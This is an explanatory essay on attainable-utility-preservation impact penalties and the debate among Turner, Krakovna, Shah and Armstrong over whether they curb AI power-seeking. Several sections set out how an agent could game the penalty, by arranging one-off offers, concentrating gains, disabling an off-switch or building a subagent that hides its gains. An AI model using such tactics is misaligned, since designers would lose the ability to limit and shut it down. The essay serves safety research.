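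Turner remarked that the penalty for a step is generally no more than λ. In the example it is slightly more, because the numerator compares the next states' values without discounting them, while the denominator includes the discount. If the best action earns the same immediate reward as doing nothing, the agent's loss from waiting is exactly γ times the difference between the two next states' values, so the penalty is λ/γ, however large the gain. The penalty for building a machine that made 500 clips a day would be 1.11λ, the same as for one that made five. Preventing the agent from building the larger machine would require a λ above 4,041, compared with 31.5 for the smaller one.

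The penalty can be much higher when the agent must first use up resources to make the gain. If building the five-clip machine also used up 30 clips, the agent's optimal value beforehand would be 15, and it would lose only 1.5 by waiting a day. Building would raise the value of the next state by 35 compared with doing nothing, and the penalty would be about 23λ. The formula therefore gives the largest penalties to investments that are only just worth making.

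A commenter on Turner's proposal thought the agent could exploit this penalty. When the best available action is extremely good, the denominator is large, so moderately good actions incur only a small penalty even if they increase the agent's future reward. This gives the agent a reason to concentrate its gains into a few steps. The commenter imagined it giving up the chance to colonise distant galaxies to reduce the penalty for taking total control of the Milky Way.

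The paperclip agent can do something similar on a smaller scale. If λ is 40, the penalty for building on an ordinary day is 44.4, so the agent prefers to work by hand. Suppose a customer then offers the agent, for one day only, a reward of 20 for an action that has no lasting effect. The denominator that day is 20, because the agent would lose that much by doing nothing. The penalty for building falls to 40 × 5/20, or 10.

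| Plan on the day of the offer, with λ = 40 | Return under R | Penalty | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the offer, then work by hand | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Refuse the offer and build | 45 | 10 | 35 |

The agent refuses the 20 and builds the machine, which it would not have built the day before. It would have a reason to arrange such offers if it could.

Turner conceded that the denominator was the least principled part of the design. He argued that the other changes followed from the idea behind AUP, whereas he had chosen this one by looking for a rescaling that made sense in many situations and that an agent couldn't use to shrink the penalty at will. The one-day offer suggests that his choice didn't fully meet those criteria.

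### Penalising only increases

The last change was to remove the absolute value, so that only increases are penalised. The original AUP also penalised decreases because its designers wanted the agent to stay able to do other things for them. That reason no longer applies when the agent's own reward, R, is the only goal, because the agent already tries to obtain R and so has reason to avoid losing the ability to do so.

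Counting decreases would also discourage some of the behaviour the designers want. An agent that accepts less reward than it could get will often let opportunities lapse, which lowers its optimal value. Suppose the paperclip agent can sell the parts for the machine for a one-off reward of 2, after which it can only ever work by hand. The state after the sale is worth 10, which is 35 less than the state after doing nothing. With the absolute value, the penalty for the sale would be 35λ/4.5, or 7.8λ, which is seven times the penalty for building the machine.

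Turner's fourth change was to count only increases, which gives the final formula:

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · max(E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)], 0) / (V*(s) − Q*(s,∅))

The agent can now sell the parts without a penalty. If λ is above 30.6, selling is its best plan. It earns 2 for the sale and then 1 a day, for a return of 11. It gives up the chance to become more productive because the penalty makes that chance worth less than the price of the parts.

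| Version of the penalty | Work by hand | Build | Work with the machine | Sell the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival as the auxiliary goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own goal, immediate reward included | 0.02λ | 0.11λ | 0.11λ | 0.73λ |
| Immediate reward removed | 0 | 0.12λ | 0 | 0.86λ |
| Rescaled | 0 | 1.11λ | 0 | 7.78λ |
| Increases only | 0 | 1.11λ | 0 | 0 |

The final formula still penalises an agent for resisting shutdown. If the agent stops its designers from switching it off, its optimal value is higher than if it had done nothing, and the formula penalises that increase.

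The designers still have to choose the no-op. Turner thought that even a random action would do, unless it systematically helped the agent to obtain more of R. The example supports this. If the baseline action were to work, the penalty for building would be 5λ/3.5, or about 1.43λ, and the agent would still avoid building at a high λ. If the baseline action were to build, the denominator would be zero, because building is optimal. Under the rule for that case, the agent takes the baseline action, so it would build.

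The formula also takes little computation. The gridworld agents learned values for 30 auxiliary functions, while this formula needs little more than a prediction of how well the agent can do at its main goal. Turner meant designers to set λ by his earlier procedure. He suggested that this would avoid catastrophe if catastrophic plans incurred, say, ten times the penalty of the most heavily penalised plan the designers would accept. The paperclip agent easily meets this condition, since working by hand has no penalty.

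The same example also shows how loose the bound on V*_AUP is. At λ = 40, with no parts to sell, the most the agent can expect under the penalised reward is 10 before building and 50 afterwards, because using the machine has no penalty. Building adds 40 to what the agent can obtain from the reward it is actually maximising, but the formula counts only the increase of 5 in the value of R. The bound holds in both states, since 10 is below 45 and 50 is no more than 50. The agent still refuses to build, but only because λ is large enough to turn that 5 into a penalty of 44.4.

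A commenter worried that Turner had reached the formula through changes that each rested largely on intuition. Turner thought the next problem could probably be fixed, because people had often announced a problem that they said doomed AUP, and it had usually turned out to be a design choice he could change. The commenter took the same history as a reason to expect a new problem in every patched version. Turner didn't regard the formula as ready for use in a very capable agent. He published it knowing of a flaw that Stuart Armstrong had pointed out to him. An agent that can restrict its own future actions, for example by building a subagent to restrain it, can make later penalties vanish.

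### The off-switch test

Turner reported one experiment with the final formula. He ran it on Correction, the gridworld level in which the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the off-switch.

He compared the formula with the model-free AUP agent, which uses auxiliary goals and looks only one step ahead. The model-free agent disables the switch whenever the penalty strength λ is 1 or less, while the agent with the final formula does so only when λ is 0.125 or less. At 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used in their gridworld experiments, only the agent with the final formula accepts shutdown.

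The two agents are penalised at different points. The model-free agent receives almost no penalty for disabling the switch, but reaching the goal ends the level, which reduces all its auxiliary values to zero and incurs a penalty of about λ. Because the goal is worth 1, reaching it is worthwhile until λ reaches 1. The agent with the final formula receives no penalty for reaching the goal, since that formula does not penalise a fall in value. It is penalised for following the best policy for R on the way there. A threshold of 0.125 would fit a route with about eight such steps, each with a penalty of roughly λ, because eight times 0.125 is 1.

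This makes the result hard to interpret. The agent may have left the switch alone because disabling it would have been a gain in power, or because the whole journey was penalised too heavily. A level with an equally long route and no off-switch would help to separate these explanations, because an agent that also stayed put there would be avoiding the journey. Turner didn't report one, and he left open whether the formula would produce the mild behaviour he wanted in richer environments.

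### Krakovna's objections

Victoria Krakovna, who had led the work on relative reachability, was surprised that Turner had chosen the agent's own reward. She had understood impact on a person to mean a change in that person's ability to get what they want. Random auxiliary goals cover the outcomes people care about reasonably well, but the agent's own reward is usually a poor approximation of what people want. She pointed out that nobody would need an impact penalty if the reward were a good approximation.

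Turner replied that the own-goal penalty isn't meant to track human interests. It relies on the catastrophic convergence conjecture, so it only has to remove the agent's incentive to gain power. The agent would want power for its own purposes, so the penalty should measure the agent's ability to achieve them.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, pointed out that this leaves a step unproved. The designers want people to remain able to pursue their goals, but the penalty restrains the agent's ability to pursue a different goal. Restraining the agent ensures what the designers want only if something links the two abilities. The obvious candidate is the agent's overall power, because if that stays low, people can do about as well as they could without the agent. Shah accepted that keeping the agent's power low would probably work, but he doubted that penalising gains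 in its own attainable utility would do so, unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing.

Krakovna also objected that the own-goal penalty can't prevent side effects, even in principle. Designers can set up AUP with random goals to penalise any loss of ability, so breaking something can reduce the agent's reward. The final own-goal formula ignores losses and measures only one goal. If the paperclip agent smashed a staple machine, its reward wouldn't change, because its prospects of making paperclips would be unaffected.

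Turner agreed that the formula would perform badly in SafeLife and called approaches of this kind "wildly inappropriate" for such problems. He said the conjecture isn't relevant there because SafeLife contains no other agents to lose power. One can think of the agent as people's only means of acting on the level, so by preserving its own abilities across many goals, it preserves theirs. When Krakovna asked about someone who cares only about the green patterns and would find their permanent destruction catastrophic, Turner answered that he had been thinking about superintelligent agents. Such an agent would realise that breaking vases would get it into trouble, and would avoid breaking them for as long as people had power over it. He therefore wanted to solve the problem of power first.

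That reply depends on people being able to notice the damage and respond in time. Krakovna next gave an example where they might not. Suppose a general-purpose AI designing new viruses in a laboratory accidentally lets one escape. The resulting pandemic could kill most or all life on Earth without making the AI any better at designing viruses. The own-goal penalty would apply to reading biology textbooks, which would improve the AI's designs, but not to causing the pandemic. She noted that accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change don't require anyone to take over the world either, so she wasn't convinced that power-seeking would be the main way a superintelligent system caused harm.

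The example is stronger evidence against the conjecture than against the formula, because Turner designed the formula to remove an incentive, and an AI that releases a virus by accident isn't acting on one. But the example also means that a designer who switched from random goals to the agent's own goal would lose some protection against accidents in order to close a loophole. This looks like a bad trade for the systems that designers can build and test, which often have accidents and are less able to find such loopholes.

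Their last disagreement was about evidence. Krakovna wrote that nobody had validated the own-goal version experimentally. Turner answered that it would be fair to say nobody had validated it thoroughly. She replied that a single off-switch gridworld was far from sufficient and called for tests in a variety of environments. Turner said he was curious about that and thought building a test environment would make a good project for someone entering the field. Krakovna was also concerned that readers might think the results for random goals in gridworlds and SafeLife, which Turner had presented just before his new proposal, also applied to the new version. He replied that he had clearly distinguished the two versions.

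Krakovna then suggested an experiment that could settle part of the dispute. The agent's task would be to put a strawberry on a plate, and it could do so without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. The designers would then vary λ. If the formula works as intended, there should be a range of λ in which the agent delivers the strawberry without taking over. She suspected that the agent would instead switch directly from doing nothing to taking over, because the penalty directly opposes the reward for the task. The paperclip agent behaves this way under the version of the formula that includes immediate reward. Under the final formula it has a middle range, because it can do a job that is rewarded on the day it is done.

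In a later discussion, Turner wrote that he had come to think penalising gains in the agent's own attainable utility was worse than penalising gains in its average attainable utility over many goals. He still thought there might be a good way to penalise an agent for becoming more able to pursue its own goal, but he no longer believed his final formula was it.

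## Whether excluding immediate reward separates power from ordinary progress

Under Turner's final formula, the paperclip agent can work by hand without a penalty because it earns the reward for each day's clips on that day. Few jobs reward each day's work so quickly. An agent that has to fetch wire before bending it, or test a drug before treating anyone, earns its reward only after a long series of steps that earn nothing. Each step leaves it better able to finish, and Rohin Shah argued that the formula can't distinguish this progress from a gain in power.

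### Getting closer and getting stronger

Turner wanted an agent that would optimise its objective without becoming more able to optimise it. Shah said he didn't know what that meant. Optimising for something means acting over time to get as much of it as possible, and becoming more able to optimise for it means doing something now that lets you get more of it later than you otherwise would. The two differ only in actions that have an immediate payoff. Shah's closest interpretation was "be greedy", which he thought would limit an agent so much that it would be useless.

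The identity for Q* gives the same result. An agent can improve on doing nothing only by getting more reward now or by reaching a better next state. The final formula penalises every improvement of the second kind, which includes both walking over to the wire and seizing the neighbour's factory.

### The same penalty for every unpaid step

Suppose that every action has a certain result. Let r be the extra immediate reward that the best action earns compared with doing nothing, and let Δ be the extra value of the state it leads to. By waiting a step, the agent loses r + γΔ, which is the denominator of the final formula. If Δ is positive, the penalty for the best action is

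λ · Δ / (r + γΔ)

When r is zero, the penalty is λ/γ (1.11λ at γ = 0.9), as it was for building the paperclip machine. The agent would incur the same penalty for walking to a shelf, mending a tool or blocking its off-switch, if that was its best action and earned no immediate reward. If half the benefit came immediately, the penalty would be half as large. So for the best action, the formula measures the share of the benefit that comes later.

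Shah reached the λ/γ result in a comment on Turner's proposal. He assumed that the world is deterministic and that reward depends only on the state. The agent's immediate reward is then the same whatever it does, so r is always zero. As long as some action beats doing nothing, every step of the best plan incurs a penalty of λ/γ. Shah summed these penalties without discounting and got an infinite total. He concluded that the agent could never switch permanently to the best policy, whatever its task.

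Under the agent's reward discounting, the total penalty is finite, at λ/(γ(1 − γ)), or about 11.1λ at γ = 0.9. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the best policy can earn at most 9 more than doing nothing forever, so the agent prefers doing nothing once λ is above 0.81. Shah's conclusion therefore holds only when λ is large enough. His complaint still applies in that case, because the agent rejects the best policy whether or not that policy involves gaining power.

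### An errand and an expansion

In a simple example of an ordinary task, an agent in a corridor needs three moves to reach a goal and earns a reward of 1 on the third. If it does nothing, it stays where it is. With γ = 0.9, its optimal value is 0.81 at the start, 0.9 after one move and 1 after two.

| Move | Value of next state if it moves | If it waits | Loss from waiting | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
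| First | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.081 | 0 | 1.11λ |
| Second | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.11λ |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The third move has no penalty because the agent's prospects fall to zero once it has collected the reward. Discounted to the start, the penalties for the two approach moves total 2.11λ and the reward is worth 0.81, so the agent finishes the errand only if λ is below about 0.38.

To compare this with the paperclip machine, we rescale the clip rewards so that the most the agent can earn in a day is also 1. Working by hand then earns 0.2 a day and working with the machine earns 1. Building has a penalised return of 9 − 1.11λ, while working by hand forever has a return of 2, so the agent builds unless λ is above 6.3. (This leaves out the option of selling the parts.) No single λ allows the errand and prevents the expansion. At λ = 1, the first agent won't walk down a corridor and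 the second builds its machine. If designers started with a high λ and lowered it, as Turner proposed, the second agent would build its machine long before the first ran its errand.

These numbers are only an illustration, but the mismatch remains even if the errand, like the machine, can keep giving reward forever. Suppose the agent returns to the start of the corridor after each errand and can run another. It incurs the penalty for the two approach moves on every trip, so the limit on λ is still 0.38. The builder incurs its penalty once and then uses the machine without further penalty. The mismatch grows as the agent becomes more patient. At γ = 0.99, the errand requires a λ below 0.49, and stopping the machine requires one above 78.

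### How long a step lasts

The designers divided the corridor into three moves. Suppose the whole walk takes three seconds, and that they could have divided it differently while keeping the discount per second the same.

| Length of a step | Steps in the errand | The agent finishes if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 | No limit |
| 1 second | 3 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 seconds | 6 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 seconds | 30 | 0.03 |

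The robot, the corridor and the goal are the same in every row. With a three-second step, the robot completes the errand in a single action, which earns an immediate reward and so has no penalty. With shorter steps, the same errand includes more actions that earn no immediate reward, each with a penalty of about λ.

Lengthening the steps to solve this would make it harder to meet Evan Hubinger's condition that greedily maximising reward within a step must be safe. If a step lasted a week, the paperclip agent could take the neighbour's machines on Monday, run them until Saturday and return them on Sunday. All the extra clips would count as immediate reward, and the next state would be no better than if the agent had done nothing, so there would be no penalty. More plans fit inside a longer step, and the designers would need some other reason to think all of them were safe.

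No choice of step length fixes both problems, because how soon an action brings reward is only weakly related to how dangerous it is. A fraudulent bank transfer can bring reward in a second, while developing a vaccine can take years to do so. The number of steps also depends on the agent's abilities. An agent that could seize a factory in one step would incur a penalty of 1.11λ, about half the penalty for walking down the corridor.

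A reader raised a version of this problem with Turner, suggesting that an agent rewarded for making paperclips might do nothing because on the next step it can only start moving its arm towards the wire, which earns no reward. Turner replied that an agent maximising its total reward can still take unrewarded steps, but he agreed that the penalty for them might be severe. This was one of the reasons he was dissatisfied with the formula.

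The designers could add rewards for useful intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. Suppose they give the corridor agent 1/3 the first time it makes each of the three moves. Moving forward then uses up a reward that was still to come, so the next state has a lower value than it would if the agent waited, and the agent finishes the errand at any λ.

This only works for steps that the designers recognise as useful. The reader gave the example of an agent that invents a new kind of paperclip machine and has to build it over many steps. The person giving the rewards couldn't know that the odd-looking parts would be worth having. The reader concluded that the agent would mostly do whatever a human thought most helpful, which an agent trained to imitate humans could do anyway. If the designers did reward progress on the machine, that progress would become immediate reward and the formula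 would no longer penalise it. The designers would then have to decide case by case, through the shaping rewards, which gains in ability are acceptable.

### Removing the rescaling

Shah noticed that the constant λ/γ came from the denominator, so he tried the formula without the denominator, which makes the penalty λ times the rise in value. He also assumed that the no-op leaves the state unchanged.

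The agent then incurs a penalty of λ · (V*(next state) − V*(present state)) whenever it moves to a better state. When these penalties are added up over a long plan, each state's value appears twice. It is added when the agent arrives and subtracted one step later, when the agent leaves. The subtraction is more heavily discounted, so the two don't quite cancel. Apart from a constant that is the same for every plan, the agent maximises the discounted sum of

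R(s) − k · V*(s)

where k = λ(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.9, k is λ/9. A state in which the agent earns 1 on every step forever has a value of 10, so at λ = 0.45 each step there counts as only 0.5. Shah's point was that the agent loses reward for being in good states, in direct proportion to how good they are according to R.

The result applies to plans in which no action is worse than doing nothing. When an action lowers the agent's value, the penalty is zero rather than negative, and this can make the agent choose a lower reward. Suppose it is in a state with no reward and can move permanently to A, where it earns 0.5 on every step, or to B, where it earns 1. Its value at the start is 9. Moving to B raises this to 10, with a penalty of λ, while moving to A lowers it to 5, with no penalty. The return is therefore 9 − λ for B and 4.5 for A, so the agent chooses A when λ is above 4.5. The calculation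 is the same whether B is a better-lit desk or control of a government.

Removing the denominator also narrows the gap in the corridor example but does not close it. The rises in value are now 0.09 and 0.1, so the agent runs the errand if λ is below 4.5. Building the machine raises the value from 9 to 10, and the agent still builds it unless λ is above 7.

Shah thought both versions of the formula resembled satisficing or quantilisation more than a measure of power. Satisficing means choosing an action that reaches some minimum expected utility, even if a better one is available. Quantilisation means taking a reference distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranking them by expected utility, and choosing at random from the top few per cent. These definitions come from *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica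 Taylor. An agent that moves to A behaves much like a satisficer.

If the own-goal penalty makes an agent safer mainly by making it accept less reward, designers could get that effect more directly. Shah said he would rather use satisficing or quantilisation, which are simpler and easier to understand. But neither method tests for power, and a satisficer can choose a takeover that meets its minimum reward. Turner and Tadepalli also extend their statistical result about power-seeking to some quantilisers.

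### An agent that foresees everything

Turner defined impact on an agent as a change in how much the agent expects to be able to get. Shah objected that a perfectly informed optimal agent's expectations never change in a deterministic world, because the agent knows from the start everything that will happen.

The corridor agent's expected return is 0.81 before it sets out. Its value rises to 0.9 after one move and 1 after two, but both equal 0.81 when discounted back to the start at 0.9 per step. The builder's expected return is 9 before it builds the machine and 10 afterwards, which also discounts to 9. Because each agent could always have done what it went on to do, neither gains anything by this measure.

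Turner agreed and extended the point to uncertain worlds. Suppose an agent takes a gamble with an even chance of leading to a state worth 12 or one worth 8. Ignoring discounting, it already values the gamble at 10, so the possible rise and fall cancel out. An optimal agent's expectations may rise on a particular occasion, but they don't rise on average. Turner wrote that when we say an agent is gaining power, it always had that power in a sense, and we have only just realised it. This made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formal version of "don't gain power".

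The final formula still penalises the agent because it compares the agent's plan with doing nothing for one step, which the agent never intended to do. Shah described this as measuring power against a "dumber" belief. He expected the results to vary a lot between environments because the comparison doesn't use what the agent knows.

Shah thought the earlier version, with auxiliary goals, was better in this respect. An agent that makes paperclips as well as possible isn't following the best policy for staples, so its ability to make staples changes as it works. Shah considered those changes a good proxy for power, though one that a strong enough optimiser could game. He thought most of that benefit disappeared when Turner removed the auxiliary goals. That left an instruction to optimise for R but not for long-term R, which Shah found a strange proxy for not gaining power.

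Turner replied that he meant power as people ordinarily perceive it, from outside the agent. People would say that an agent had gained power if it acquired a fortune, even if it had foreseen this perfectly. He suggested that this intuition concerns opportunities that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and exploit, and admitted that it has some strange edge cases.

Suppose the designers instead measure the value of each state for a reference planner that can walk down a corridor but would never build a machine. For that planner, the rescaled value is 2 without the machine and 10 with it, so the measured gain from building is 8, whereas the optimal value rose by only 1. If the penalty has no denominator, the agent stops building when λ is above about 0.9 and still runs the errand when λ is below 4.5. Any λ between those values produces the behaviour the designers want.

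Turner didn't propose this formula, and it has a weakness. If the agent discovered a software flaw that the reference planner could never exploit, the planner's value would stay the same, so the agent would receive no penalty. The designers would also need a good model of which opportunities a person notices.

Shah made a related objection to relying on the ordinary notion of power. If designers could appeal to how people perceive things, they could equally tell an agent to be nice, follow norms or do what they mean. All of these require some knowledge of humans, and so does power as humans perceive it. He accepted that there was more hope of defining power than niceness without reference to humans, but then the objection about the perfectly informed agent applied again. Turner later clarified that he had been defending only the idea, and that if the idea was right, this should raise confidence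 in the existing formulas only slightly.

### The factory manager

To show that the idea makes sense, Turner imagined telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but that he would be fired if he increased production capacity or upgraded the machines. The manager could still plan ahead, anticipating and preventing problems while keeping capacity where it started.

Turner also compared three plans. In the first, an agent makes ten paperclips a day. In the second, it still makes only ten a day, but it also takes over the planet and controls a conglomerate that could make millions of paperclips. In the third, it takes over the planet and makes the millions of paperclips. The first two plans produce the same number of paperclips, but the second gives the agent far more power.

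This shows that output and power are different. But an agent rewarded only for paperclips has no reason to prefer the second plan to the first, even without a penalty. The difficulty is finding a penalty that makes the agent prefer the first plan to both the third plan and doing nothing.

Shah replied that the manager's instructions made sense to him only because Turner had named the forbidden actions, and even then he was unsure what the instructions covered. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy another factory, force the staff to work longer hours, use propaganda to persuade people to give him paperclips, or switch to a steel with fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to optimise for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it.

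Some of these cases can be worked out with the final formula, if the agent is in the manager's place and each action that brings no immediate reward is the best one available.

| Action | Penalty at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Spend a day building a machine | 1.11λ |
| Spend a day repairing a broken machine | 1.11λ |
| Spend a day on propaganda that brings in free clips from then on | 1.11λ |
| Force staff to work late today, with no effect on tomorrow | 0 |
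| Change to better steel without interrupting production | 0 |

The formula doesn't penalise changing the steel because it assumes that an agent that waits will make the change tomorrow, so the next state is worth the same either way. The staff might well prefer a repaired machine to a forced late shift, but the penalties depend on how long the agent works without reward.

The analogy and the formula also treat the repair differently. Turner's manager has to keep capacity where it was at the start of the month, and a repair only restores it. The formula compares repairing the machine with leaving it broken for another day, so the repair counts as a gain. A baseline fixed at the start of the month would allow repairs, but a fixed starting baseline also led the sushi agent to interfere with a customer's lunch.

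Turner told Shah that these were good questions and that he still had an intuition that there was something to the idea. In the later discussion about the arm and the wire, he explained that he had wanted the agent to carry out plans using its "current level of resources", with a severe penalty for gaining more. He compared it to a walker at 1,050 feet who may explore any land between 1,000 and 1,400 feet, and can go a long way within those limits. Turner said the equations didn't fully capture this, and he doubted that anything simple would.

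Another way to draw the line is to separate actions that are valuable in themselves from those that are only a means to something else. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP (2021), raised this distinction with Turner, crediting Victoria Krakovna. They were discussing a different problem, how to get an agent to close a door behind it without also getting it to undo a cure for cancer. Turner's intuition was that the distinction would get messy and that an agent could exploit edge cases. A more basic obstacle for power gain is that walking down the corridor and building the machine are both means to an end, so the distinction doesn't separate them.

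### Penalising the average gain

By 2021, Turner preferred to penalise the agent's average gain over many goals because he thought this gave the agent more sensible incentives. A variation on the corridor suggests why. Suppose the agent earns 1 on every step once it has reached the far end, so the walk has a return of 7.29. The penalty is λ times any rise in value, without rescaling.

On the three moves, the agent's value for its own goal rises by 0.81, 0.9 and 1 compared with waiting. The discounted penalty totals 2.43λ, and the agent stays at the start if λ is above 3. Suppose the designers instead average over four goals, one for being at each position in the corridor. Each move takes the agent closer to some positions and further from others, so the average rises by 0.43 on the first move, stays the same on the second and falls on the third. The agent then completes the walk as long as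 λ is below about 17.

If every auxiliary goal would benefit from the machine as much as paperclips do, building it still raises the average by 1, and a λ above 7 still deters the agent. Any λ between 7 and 17 would then allow the walk and prevent the expansion. Moving towards one goal often means moving away from another, while a generally useful resource helps with most of them.

The example depends on a convenient choice of goals. If only one auxiliary goal in ten involved the machine, building it would raise the average by 0.1, and λ would have to be above 70 to prevent it, which is far too high to allow the walk. Penalising the average also brings back the loophole that led Turner to use the agent's own goal.

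On AXRP, Turner said he leaned towards thinking there was no clean way, within utility maximisation, to stop an agent from wanting power. He still saw a chance of finding a measure that would not penalise ordinary widget-making.

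## How self-imposed limits and subagents defeat the penalty

Every version of the penalty relies on V* or Q*, which describe the best return one particular agent could get through its own actions. An agent can keep these values low by limiting its own later actions while something else pursues its goal. Stuart Armstrong worked out how far this undermines attainable utility preservation. In his clearest case, the agent builds a subagent, a second agent whose abilities the penalty does not measure directly.

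### Two robots and two buttons

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong puts a robot in a gridworld with a blue button and a red button. Its task gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the blue button. The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button. A robot that is d moves from the red button has an attainable utility of γᵈ for that goal. The robot starts eight moves away, so at γ = 0.9 its attainable utility is 0.43.

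Suppose the penalty is λ times any rise above the inaction baseline, the value the robot would have if it had never acted. Nothing in this world moves by itself, so the baseline stays at 0.43. The short route to the blue button takes nine moves but passes beside the red one. If λ is high, the robot instead takes a winding corridor of 28 moves that never brings it closer than eight moves to the red button. The delay cuts the discounted reward from 0.39 to 0.05.

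The parts of a second robot lie beside the first. The robot can assemble them and send the subagent down the short route.

| Situation | Robot's attainable utility | Subagent's attainable utility | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at the start, no subagent | 0.43 | – | 0 |
| Robot one move from the red button | 0.90 | – | 0.47λ |
| Robot at the start, subagent one move from the red button | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0 |

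In the last row, one robot stands next to the red button, but the penalty depends on the other robot, which is still eight moves away. Building the subagent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 moves.

This works only if the robot gives up some control. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south", shouting would be the robot's best plan for the red goal, and the robot's attainable utility would rise to 0.90. The subagent must also keep off the red button. If the short route ran over that button, the robot could get the red reward just by waiting, so its attainable utility would climb towards 1 as the subagent approached. The penalty, which was meant to limit what the robot could do, now mostly limits the two robots' actual behaviour.

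An earlier post by Armstrong, *Appendix*, describes a more obvious gain in power. Teleporters line a long corridor, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on. The auxiliary goal is to be on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting, so the penalty depends on its distance from the nearest teleporter. On its own, the robot zigzags along the corridor, staying exactly two moves from a teleporter. If it builds a subagent, the subagent walks straight into a teleporter and jumps to the blue button.

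### Why doing nothing then costs nothing

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, which starts afresh at each step, the subagent can do even more. If the robot does nothing, its action matches the baseline and the penalty is zero. Once the subagent is running, the robot can do nothing forever and avoid any penalty, whatever the subagent does, so only the steps that build the subagent can incur one.

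Armstrong's robot avoids that penalty too. It assembles the subagent without legs, programs it to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the robot wants, and attaches the legs last. Throughout, the robot's quickest way to get the red reward is to walk to the button itself. The two idle turns prevent the subagent from offering a quicker way, so the robot's attainable utility never changes. The robot has to finalize the program early, because if it could still reprogram a nearly finished subagent, it could send the subagent to the red button, and the robot's attainable utility might rise.

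Armstrong also gave a version that works for any set of auxiliary goals. The subagent watches the agent's next step. If the agent starts on the best plan for one of the auxiliary goals, the subagent dismantles itself. Otherwise it pursues the main goal. Each auxiliary Q-value is calculated as if the agent will follow the best plan for that auxiliary goal, which would lead the subagent to dismantle itself. The agent follows none of those plans, so the subagent survives.

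Instead of dismantling itself, the subagent could help or hinder the agent just enough to keep the attainable utility the same, and it only has to do this for whichever goal the agent appears to be pursuing. Even if the subagent can't get the balance exactly right, the agent can still gain by building it, provided the penalty is smaller than for the agent's other useful actions.

A commenter objected that this is circular because the subagent's behaviour depends on which plan is best for the agent, which in turn depends on the subagent's behaviour. Armstrong replied that the agent wrote the program and knows how the subagent will react. The two can also use a clear signal. In the gridworld, for example, any move towards the red button could be the signal for the subagent to get out of the way.

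The own-goal penalty makes a subagent harder to hide, because a subagent that pursues R improves the agent's prospects for R. Armstrong gets around this by timing when the subagent starts, an idea Turner says a commenter called Ofer had first. Suppose the subagent takes N steps to build. If the agent finishes it in N steps, the subagent restrains the agent for one step and then starts maximising R. If the agent takes N + 1 steps, the subagent starts maximising R immediately. The subagent therefore starts at the same time whether or not the agent pauses for a step.

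Suppose the paperclip agent, which earns a reward of 1 a day making clips by hand, can spend a day building a subagent that makes ten clips a day. Once the subagent exists, the agent makes no clips itself. With γ = 0.9, the subagent is worth 100 in discounted reward from the day it starts.

| Subagent's program | V* after building today | V* after doing nothing today | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
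| Start at once | 100 | 90 | 1.11λ |
| Lose a day if built today | 90 | 90 | 0 |

With the second program, the agent gives up one day of the subagent's output and escapes the penalty at any λ. Armstrong requires building to be close to the best plan for R. Here, building today returns 81, slightly less than the 82 from making one clip by hand and building tomorrow. If building today were exactly the best plan, doing nothing would be equally good, and under Turner's rule for a zero denominator, the agent would do nothing.

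Longer projects need a more careful program. If the subagent took two days to build, the agent would still have its free pause after the first day and could use it to make a clip. This small advantage would add a penalty of λ for the first day's work, so the subagent's program would have to cancel that advantage too.

A reader of Turner's proposal asked how an agent under a strict penalty would ever become able to build a subagent. Armstrong replied that such an agent has huge potential power from the start, because potential power includes everything its best strategy could achieve. The penalty is supposed to stop the agent from turning potential power into actual power, but a well-designed subagent lets the agent do so without raising the measured value.

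### Lost ability and gained ability

Under the inaction baseline, whether a penalty survives depends on whether it applies to losses or gains. Consider one auxiliary goal and three quantities:

- B is the agent's attainable utility under the baseline;
- P_agent is the most the agent can now get for that goal, given how the subagent will respond;
- P_pair is the most the two could get if both pursued it.

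P_pair is never less than P_agent, because the pair can do anything the agent can bring about alone. A strong penalty on losses keeps P_agent at or above B, so

P_pair ≥ P_agent ≥ B

and the pair keeps the ability that the designers wanted to preserve. A strong penalty on gains keeps P_agent at or below B, but this puts no upper limit on P_pair. With the subagent beside the red button, B and P_agent are both 0.43 and P_pair is 0.90. The penalty does still limit the return that the pair actually earns on the auxiliary goal, which can't exceed P_agent.

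Armstrong illustrates the protection against losses with a subagent that has no legs. The robot, now 15 moves from the red button, would have to give up its legs to make the subagent mobile. If the subagent then acts independently and never presses the button, the robot's attainable utility falls from 0.21 to zero. If the subagent does press the button, the robot can't earn the one-off reward again, so its attainable utility also falls to zero. The robot can avoid the loss only by building a subagent that obeys it.

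A penalty on gains therefore favours a subagent that the robot can't control, while a penalty on losses favours one that it can. AUP penalises both gains and losses by using the absolute value. In Armstrong's example, a subagent could avoid both penalties by staying close enough to press the red button when asked, but always taking exactly eight turns to reach it. He compares this to keeping little cash on hand while carrying a bank card.

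His results for a cleverly designed subagent are:

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Fails | Holds |
| Losses in the agent's ability, as in relative reachability | Fails | Holds |
| Gains in the agent's ability | Fails | Mostly fails |

The first row covers "twenty billion questions", Armstrong's earlier proposal to track a huge number of facts about the world. The other two rows cover what Armstrong calls indexical measures, which are defined relative to one agent. AUP combines these two measures, so under the inaction baseline it keeps its protection against losses but little of its protection against gains.

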